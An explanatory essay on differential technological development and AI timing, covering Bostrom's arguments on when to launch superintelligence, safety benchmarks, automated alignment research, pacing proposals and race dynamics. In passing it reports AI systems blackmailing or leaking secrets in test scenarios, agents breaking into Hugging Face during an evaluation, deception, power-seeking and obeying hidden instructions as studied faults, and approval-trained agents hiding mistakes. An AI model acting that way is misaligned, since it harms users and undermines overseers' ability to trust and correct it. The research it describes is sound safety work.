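A better search tool that both sides share helps the attackers at first and the defenders later. So Bostrom was too quick to call a development neutral because it advances both sides equally. Whether to speed up such a tool depends on the current situation and on how dangerous the situation in the middle rows of the table would be. If a single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, even the last row offers little reassurance.

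### Who does the steering?

Bostrom concedes that how much "we" can affect the rate of development depends on who "we" refers to. No one controls the world's research, so one laboratory may pursue a dangerous project even if most others agree not to.

Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

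The same arithmetic favours protective technologies. If ten funders consider a useful defence and each has an 80% chance of wrongly turning it down, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. One funder can be enough to start work on a defence, whereas holding a technology back takes nearly everybody. Researchers also prefer new money to cuts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar point when it considers a few years of differential development, in which science is not slowed down and effort is only directed "towards goals other than its *acceleration*".

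This is a good reason to put most of the effort into protection. It also poses a difficulty for the other half of Bostrom's proposal, delaying dangerous technologies, especially in fields that are growing fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI, includes a formula for how long a milestone takes if research gets a smaller share of resources. If progress is proportional to the resources spent on it and a milestone is ten years away, a universal agreement to halve research's share would delay the milestone by about eight years when total resources grow by 3% a year, but by only one year when they double every year.

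## Superintelligence first: the 2002 case for getting it early, and its revision

In 2002 Bostrom also applied differential technological development to AI. He named superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting and argued that people should get it early, before advanced nanotechnology.

### The 2002 argument

In 2002, Bostrom thought a superintelligence could advise people on policy. He also expected it to make nanotechnology advance much faster, which would shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He acknowledged that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but said people would have to face them "at some point no matter what".

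To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of destroying humanity on their own, but that a superintelligence could cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

This is a good argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but a weaker one for developing it early. People could get the same order by delaying nanotechnology. They may also be better prepared for superintelligence if it arrives later. In the example, if the extra years of preparation reduced its risk from 10% to 1%, the chance of surviving both technologies would still be 89% even if nanotechnology came first.

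The argument was also more persuasive in 2002 than it is now. At the time, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above a badly programmed superintelligence as a cause of extinction, so he was proposing to accept a smaller danger early to reduce a larger one. Most people who work on these risks would now reverse that ranking. A superintelligence might still help against engineered pandemics or nuclear war, but someone would have to make a new case for each.

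Bostrom allows one main exception to getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, so it might be better to have it first if it matters that superintelligence comes from uploads and not from AI. An upload would at least start with a human being's memories and values. But elsewhere in the paper he describes an upload that improves its own intelligence, uses each improvement to make more, and gets far ahead of everyone else. If it were selfish, it could stop others from uploading and shape the world to its own taste. He counts this as an existential disaster, so getting nanotechnology first for the sake of uploading would help only if the right person were uploaded first.

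### Risks that accumulate and risks of a transition

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes risks that accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them from "step risks", which come with a particular change and end once it is complete. This distinction makes the gap in the earlier argument easier to see. Toby Ord later called step risks "transition risks", as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

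Imagine a village at the foot of a volcano. The longer the villagers stay, the more likely an eruption is to kill them. They can leave for good by crossing an icy mountain pass, but the crossing is also dangerous. Leaving sooner would spare them some years under the volcano but wouldn't make the crossing safer, while waiting until they have ropes and better boots might.

If superintelligence would put an end to the other risks, the chance of getting through is

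(1 − h)^t × (1 − p)

where h is the yearly risk from everything else, t the number of years people wait and p the risk of the transition when they make it. With h at 0.1%, ten years' delay costs 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about one percentage point. The delay is worth it only if it lowers the transition risk by more than that. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a civilisation that would have died in the transition anyway has less to lose by waiting. If p starts at 20%, a reduction of 0.8 points is enough.)

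In Binder's model, people should stop delaying superintelligence once the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition falls to the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. If the other risks are 0.1% a year, people should wait about 29 years, until the transition risk is below 1%. If the other risks are 2% a year, which might be reasonable in a world full of nanotechnology weapons, they should wait only about two years. Bostrom's advice to hurry therefore makes sense only if the other risks are high.

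Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even worse odds, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 60% to 30% might lead a developer to launch a system it otherwise wouldn't have.

### From speed to preparation

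*Superintelligence* is much more cautious than the 2002 passage. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the book as advocating careful safety work before any rush towards advanced AI. The book ends by presenting the reduction of existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". It shifts attention from the other dangers that a superintelligence might remove to the danger of creating one. This is consistent with the earlier preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology, since people can want one technology to come before another and still want both to come late.

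Others took the case for preparation much further. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

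The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date. Its first condition, a low transition risk, fits the arithmetic above. The requirement of public support does not, because it concerns who has the right to take the risk, which no estimate of h or p can settle. Yudkowsky and Soares also set no time limit on their treaty, but they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So the disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about how long to wait.

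### The people who die waiting

The formula above counts only disasters that befall humanity as a whole, so it leaves out ordinary deaths, which Bostrom had already raised in 2002. Many people alive today would like to live to see a posthuman world. If a good future has to include most of them, he wrote, then even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. A note adds that the 150,000 deaths a day would then be part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom called the question of whether a good future has to include them a "profound axiological problem", a problem about what is valuable, and left it open. In 2003 he argued that if future people count equally, even a very long delay that lowers existential risk can be worthwhile.

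In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, only more slowly. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

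His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

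(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people would seriously consider only those two options, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. The expected number of remaining years is greatest if the launch comes after

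t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If t comes out negative, the best time is now. Here are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
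| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The strangest entry is to launch now despite a 50% risk of killing everyone. If people launch at once, each has a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If they wait a year, the risk falls to 49.5%, but one person in 40 dies in the meantime. Those deaths outweigh the added safety, so each person's chance falls to about 49% (0.975 × 0.505).

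That entry is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. If people are also somewhat averse to risk, it becomes about four years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and for this entry he is right. The results vary much less when safety research is fast. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is under five years on all of these assumptions.

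### A short pause at the end

In another version of the model, safety research goes faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects the most valuable time for it to come just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence. They could then study the actual system and even use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

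Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50% today, and research lowers it by 10% a year until AGI arrives. Bostrom's planner would then do best to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch once the risk has fallen to about 15%. If the planner could also speed up the work beforehand, the best launch date would be 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

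Testing also helps if developers act on the results. In the same scenario, when the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch is better for them. Policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off would therefore set an even earlier date. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would choose a later one, because the young could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old people are now so often ill and lonely.

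### The replies

Mindplex calls the paper a "striking evolution" in Bostrom's thinking. His values may have changed less than that suggests, since he raised the same consideration in 2002 and says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but left this for later work that he says may never get done.

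Many critics think Bostrom left out the most important consideration. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. His answer is fair about families but doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Many living people have that wish, so a view that counts only living people could still give it weight.

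Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is true, but Habryka needed only the weaker claim that people are not indifferent to extinction. One of Bostrom's defenders cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked without further explanation, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to it.

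Another commenter measured how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. This is the most damaging reply, because it accepts nearly all of his assumptions and finds that even a modest concern for future people is enough to overturn the case for haste.

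The model also ignores how the extra years are distributed. In a note, Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Others doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97% to about 0.001%.

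Several people asked why superintelligence should be the only way to stop people dying of old age. Bostrom accepts that other medical progress would change when to launch it. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. But he never estimates how likely such progress is, although his conclusion depends on it as much as on the rate of safety research, for which he considers many values.

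Kulveit also expected people to cite the paper as a general argument for acceleration, despite its caveats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper in much the same way and was appalled. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

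### Who could pause?

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because an attempt to pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement, which could become oppressive, and the ban might never end. One commenter called most of this list "strawmen", and argued that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but that one in 2026 probably would not.

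Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the present lead at "a small number of months", while the best pause in many of his scenarios lasts more than a year. For a pause that long, competitors would have to agree to stop as well. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

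## Differential development applied to AI: safety research, defensive tools and slower capability growth

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for speeding up AI safety research and slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Safety researchers would then start catching up well before launch, instead of waiting for a pause just before it. This helps only if safeguards advance faster than dangerous capabilities.

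### Safety research that improves the product

A method that makes an AI system safer often makes it a better product too. Fortune (2026) reported that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which helped it win business from large companies. This gives companies a commercial reason to work on safety, but the revenue also helps fund the next, more powerful model, so the work may not advance safety faster than capabilities.

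Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

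| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
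| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

Even the choice of formula can cause this. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as

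Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time with 90% confidence is slightly miscalibrated but scores 0.05, which is much better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

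A property with a high correlation can still be important, but the correlation suggests that it will improve anyway as models grow, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse. This is sensible advice for choosing projects, but it leaves out timing, because a property can improve with every generation and still be inadequate when a model first becomes dangerous.

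The models in that study are long out of date, and later work has found a weaker correlation, at least in tests of what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability with how inclined they were to misuse dangerous capabilities. The correlation between ability and safety was about 0.10, so ability would explain only about 1% of the variation in safety.

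Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on two knowledge tests also tended to do better at ordinary retail-service tasks (correlation 0.60), but to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models, so the study shows that smarter models can't be counted on to be safer, but doesn't establish that they are less safe.

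Wang and colleagues also show that the scores can be unreliable. In one benchmark, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what an AI agent did. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a better headline score than five of the 21 real models. A funder who relied on that score could easily back the wrong work.

Still, targeted safety work seems to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that safety training reduced the agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. This is encouraging for differential development, which depends on people being able to improve safety separately from general capabilities.

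### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, asked how alignment could keep up when models were already helping to build their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other models:

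- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- answering a harmful request in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agent posted its findings to a shared forum and tried again. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

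A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, though its ordinary average would be 53%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

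For all ten faults, the top method scored higher than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also did better in nearly all of the simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours designing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

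Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault, and some of the best scores will have been lucky. If every score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it is, and the best of four about three points better. That much luck cannot explain a gap of 65 points, but the researchers' lack of feedback might explain much of it.

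A smaller trial is more relevant to the order of development, because developers will eventually need weaker models to help align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison somewhat overstates Sonnet's success, because Sonnet had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the score on the same audit.

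None of this ensures that adequate safety methods will arrive before dangerous abilities. The capability check rejects methods that make a model worse at other things, but it would pass one that made the model much better at them. Companies can also use similar agents for capability research. Suppose that adequate safety methods are ten years away and dangerous abilities are twelve years away. If agents double the speed of safety research and quadruple the speed of capability research, the safety methods will arrive in five years, two years after the dangerous abilities.

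*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect this kind of imbalance. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure the result and quickly try again. Alignment researchers cannot release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they must use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean.

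Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents trained the same way may also have the same blind spots, so even a large number of studies could lead to a confident but false conclusion that the next model is safe.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that already had benchmarks. They accept that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Anthropic already had one such surprise when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

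### Giving defenders the tools first

Another approach is to protect whatever a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, might attack. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his November 2023 blog post *My techno-optimism*. The d/acc research group describes the post as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, differential and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. Unchained reports that Buterin sees these aims as linked. His update of the essay, *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), kept all four.

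Buterin shares Bostrom's preference for defensive technology but not his 2002 exception for responsible countries. He wants to spread power widely, partly because he thinks this discourages people from attacking each other.

According to Coinlive's summary, Buterin's 2025 update proposes making AI users, deployers and developers liable for harm, and creating a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial hardware. Liability suits a decentralised approach much better than a global pause does, because no central authority has to decide in advance which projects are dangerous, whereas someone has to control a pause.

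The idea has attracted investors. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about the essay, reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by it. This suggests that people can speed up defence without a treaty, though investment in defensive companies does not yet show that attacks have become harder.

AI developers can also help defenders by giving them a new model before anyone else. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refused advanced hacking requests.

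A simple example shows why a head start could matter. Suppose a new model reveals 100 flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair ten a week. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can exploit 100 flaws in the first week, 90 in the second, and so on, for a total of 550 weekly opportunities. If defenders get it eight weeks earlier, only 20 flaws remain when the attackers start, and the total falls to 30.

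This is the clearest case of changing the order, since the same technology reaches defenders first. The advantage ends when attackers steal the model or get a similar one elsewhere, and it helps only organisations that install the repairs. Early access to Astra doesn't by itself show that defenders gained. Good evidence would be a count of serious flaws they repaired before attackers could use them, followed by a fall in successful attacks.

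Staged access also does not prevent accidents before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own evaluation. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued more generally that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. He was responding to an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### Slowing capabilities

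On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives the total as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea and said the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if companies and governments did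 not prepare, they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

Amodei went further in September, writing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

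Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would embed outside evaluators in its staff and give them the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast", and he was not asking for a halt.

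Amodei's proposal would change the order of events if safety research continued at full speed while capabilities slowed. A common objection is that safety researchers need to study the newest models, so their work would slow too. Amodei answers that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His answer is plausible for faults that already exist, but less so for faults that appear only in more capable systems.

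### The race objection

The usual reply is that a company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Here is a version with invented numbers. Two equally matched developers can either slow down or race. Getting ahead is worth 90 points, falling behind 10, and finishing level 50. A disaster leaves both with nothing, and its probability is 10% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. One developer's expected score is then:

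| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 45 | 8.5 |
| Race | 76.5 | 40 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 40 points each, when they could have had 45.

The result depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. Suppose they put the chance of disaster at 55% if one of them races and 60% if both do. If its rival slows down, a developer now scores only 40.5 by racing, compared with 45 by slowing down too. Each would therefore prefer to slow down if it could trust the other to do the same. If the rival races, racing is still better, scoring 20 rather than 4.5.

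This is why evidence of danger and ways of checking on rivals are more useful together than separately. The Hugging Face incident made the danger more vivid, and Amodei argues that embedded evaluators would make voluntary standards easier to verify. Evaluators would be much less useful if developers still believed racing was fairly safe.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do so too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, which would stage access without slowing development.

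Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given Beijing some reason for suspicion by insisting that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and by supporting restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

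Companies paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI did so for two weeks in August and a second time in September, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Two weeks is 2% to 4% of the year or two that Amodei wanted. A short pause can still change the order in which safeguards and capabilities arrive if the company resumes only when a particular safeguard is ready, and OpenAI did restart its frontier training in October without live internet access. That changed how OpenAI trained its models, but the company had not agreed to a slower pace.

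By November, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary actions. Mowshowitz examined it in December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and was still asking what concrete steps pacing required.

### Should careful developers stay in front?

Anthropic's strategy depends on being a leading AI developer. Amodei argues that if careful people refuse to build powerful AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. In his view, by staying at the frontier, Anthropic can show that a safe company can succeed and push others to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". After the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic stressed "the need for democracies to keep the lead".

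This is close to Bostrom's 2002 exception for responsible countries, and has the same weakness, since every developer can consider itself the responsible one.

Anthropic's policy on pausing shows how much competition limits even a company that worries about safety. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

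This change can be reasonably defended, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a reckless one. But if two companies follow the same rule and are level, neither will pause, however dangerous their models are. If one is ahead, it can pause only until the other catches up, and Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months. The decision to pause then depends more on the competitor's progress than on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's suspension of some training that summer shows that it will still stop particular work, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its competitive position.

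The best evidence for a race to the top is that rivals copy Anthropic. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In another example, Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators and OpenAI soon did the same. That promise is fairly easy to make, though, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing its AI development.

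Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Recruits and customers can value its safety practices even if its models are a few months behind, so influencing rivals is a good reason to remain a serious competitor but a much weaker reason to be first.

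## A framework for international action

Bostrom's second recommendation in 2002 was a framework that would let countries act together, because a careful country, much like a careful company, can slow down only until its competitors catch up.

### Why national laws are not enough

Protection against existential risk is a global public good, so a framework would have to share the cost among countries. It would also have to bind the less scrupulous countries, because national bans on a destructive form of nanotechnology would protect nobody if those countries kept developing it.

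Bostrom had in mind an agreement to limit, but not completely ban, laboratories' use of assemblers until a defence was ready. States would back the limits with thorough monitoring. In the longer run, he wanted governments to rely less on their own strength and to build "an integrated international security system" that could prevent arms races. He did not specify which policies or institutions would achieve this.

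### The price of a signature

Bostrom wrote that strategic bargaining might make it impossible to bribe every irresponsible country into a treaty, even if everyone would be better off if every country joined.

Suppose ten states would each gain 10 from a treaty that fails unless all of them sign, for a total gain of 100. Because any state can block the treaty, each can demand more than its own 10. If one state demands 15, the other nine still share 85, or about 9.4 each, so it makes sense for them to pay. If six states demand 15, they take 90 and leave only 2.5 for each of the other four. Seven would demand 105, which is more than the treaty is worth, and all ten would demand 150. The treaty then fails, although every state would have gained 10 if they had all signed without demanding extra.

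Economists call this the holdout problem. A landowner can cause the same trouble by refusing to sell the last field on a railway's route, but a government can force him to sell at a fair price. Nobody has that authority over states. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out that, without it, states may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all of them. He considers decentralisation "fatal to the collective good" in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. States often do better when they deal with each other repeatedly, because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but if a state cheats on a treaty against a terminal risk, there may be no next round.

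Unanimity is harder to reach among many countries. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99% likely to sign a treaty, and each decided independently, the chance that all would sign would be only about 14%. In practice governments watch one another, so a treaty that has gained many members may attract the rest, but this takes time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warned that holdouts and opposition at home can delay an agreement for decades. During the delay, countries that had been willing to join may change their minds.

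### Best efforts, sums and weakest links

One country's refusal to cooperate does not always matter. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon describes a school of thought in which issues such as trade, arms control and the environment may have different strategic structures, which affect the prospects for cooperation. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. The table shows how much protection three countries get if they contribute 9, 5 and 1.

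| What determines the result | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| The sum of all efforts | 15 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| The weakest link | 1 | Eradicating smallpox |

If astronomers found a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, a single rich country would gain enough from deflecting it to pay the whole cost. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* concludes that only technical feasibility would limit the response. Each government able to deflect the asteroid might still prefer another to pay, but none would let it hit to save the money.

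Smallpox was different, because the virus could spread again from any country that failed to stop it. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and *Resources* doubts that eradication would succeed today. Rich countries had a selfish reason to help the countries least able to stop the virus, because eradication would let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous.

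Pandemic control combines these types. Containing an outbreak depends heavily on the country that is worst at it, but one laboratory can invent a vaccine for everyone if other countries can get enough doses.

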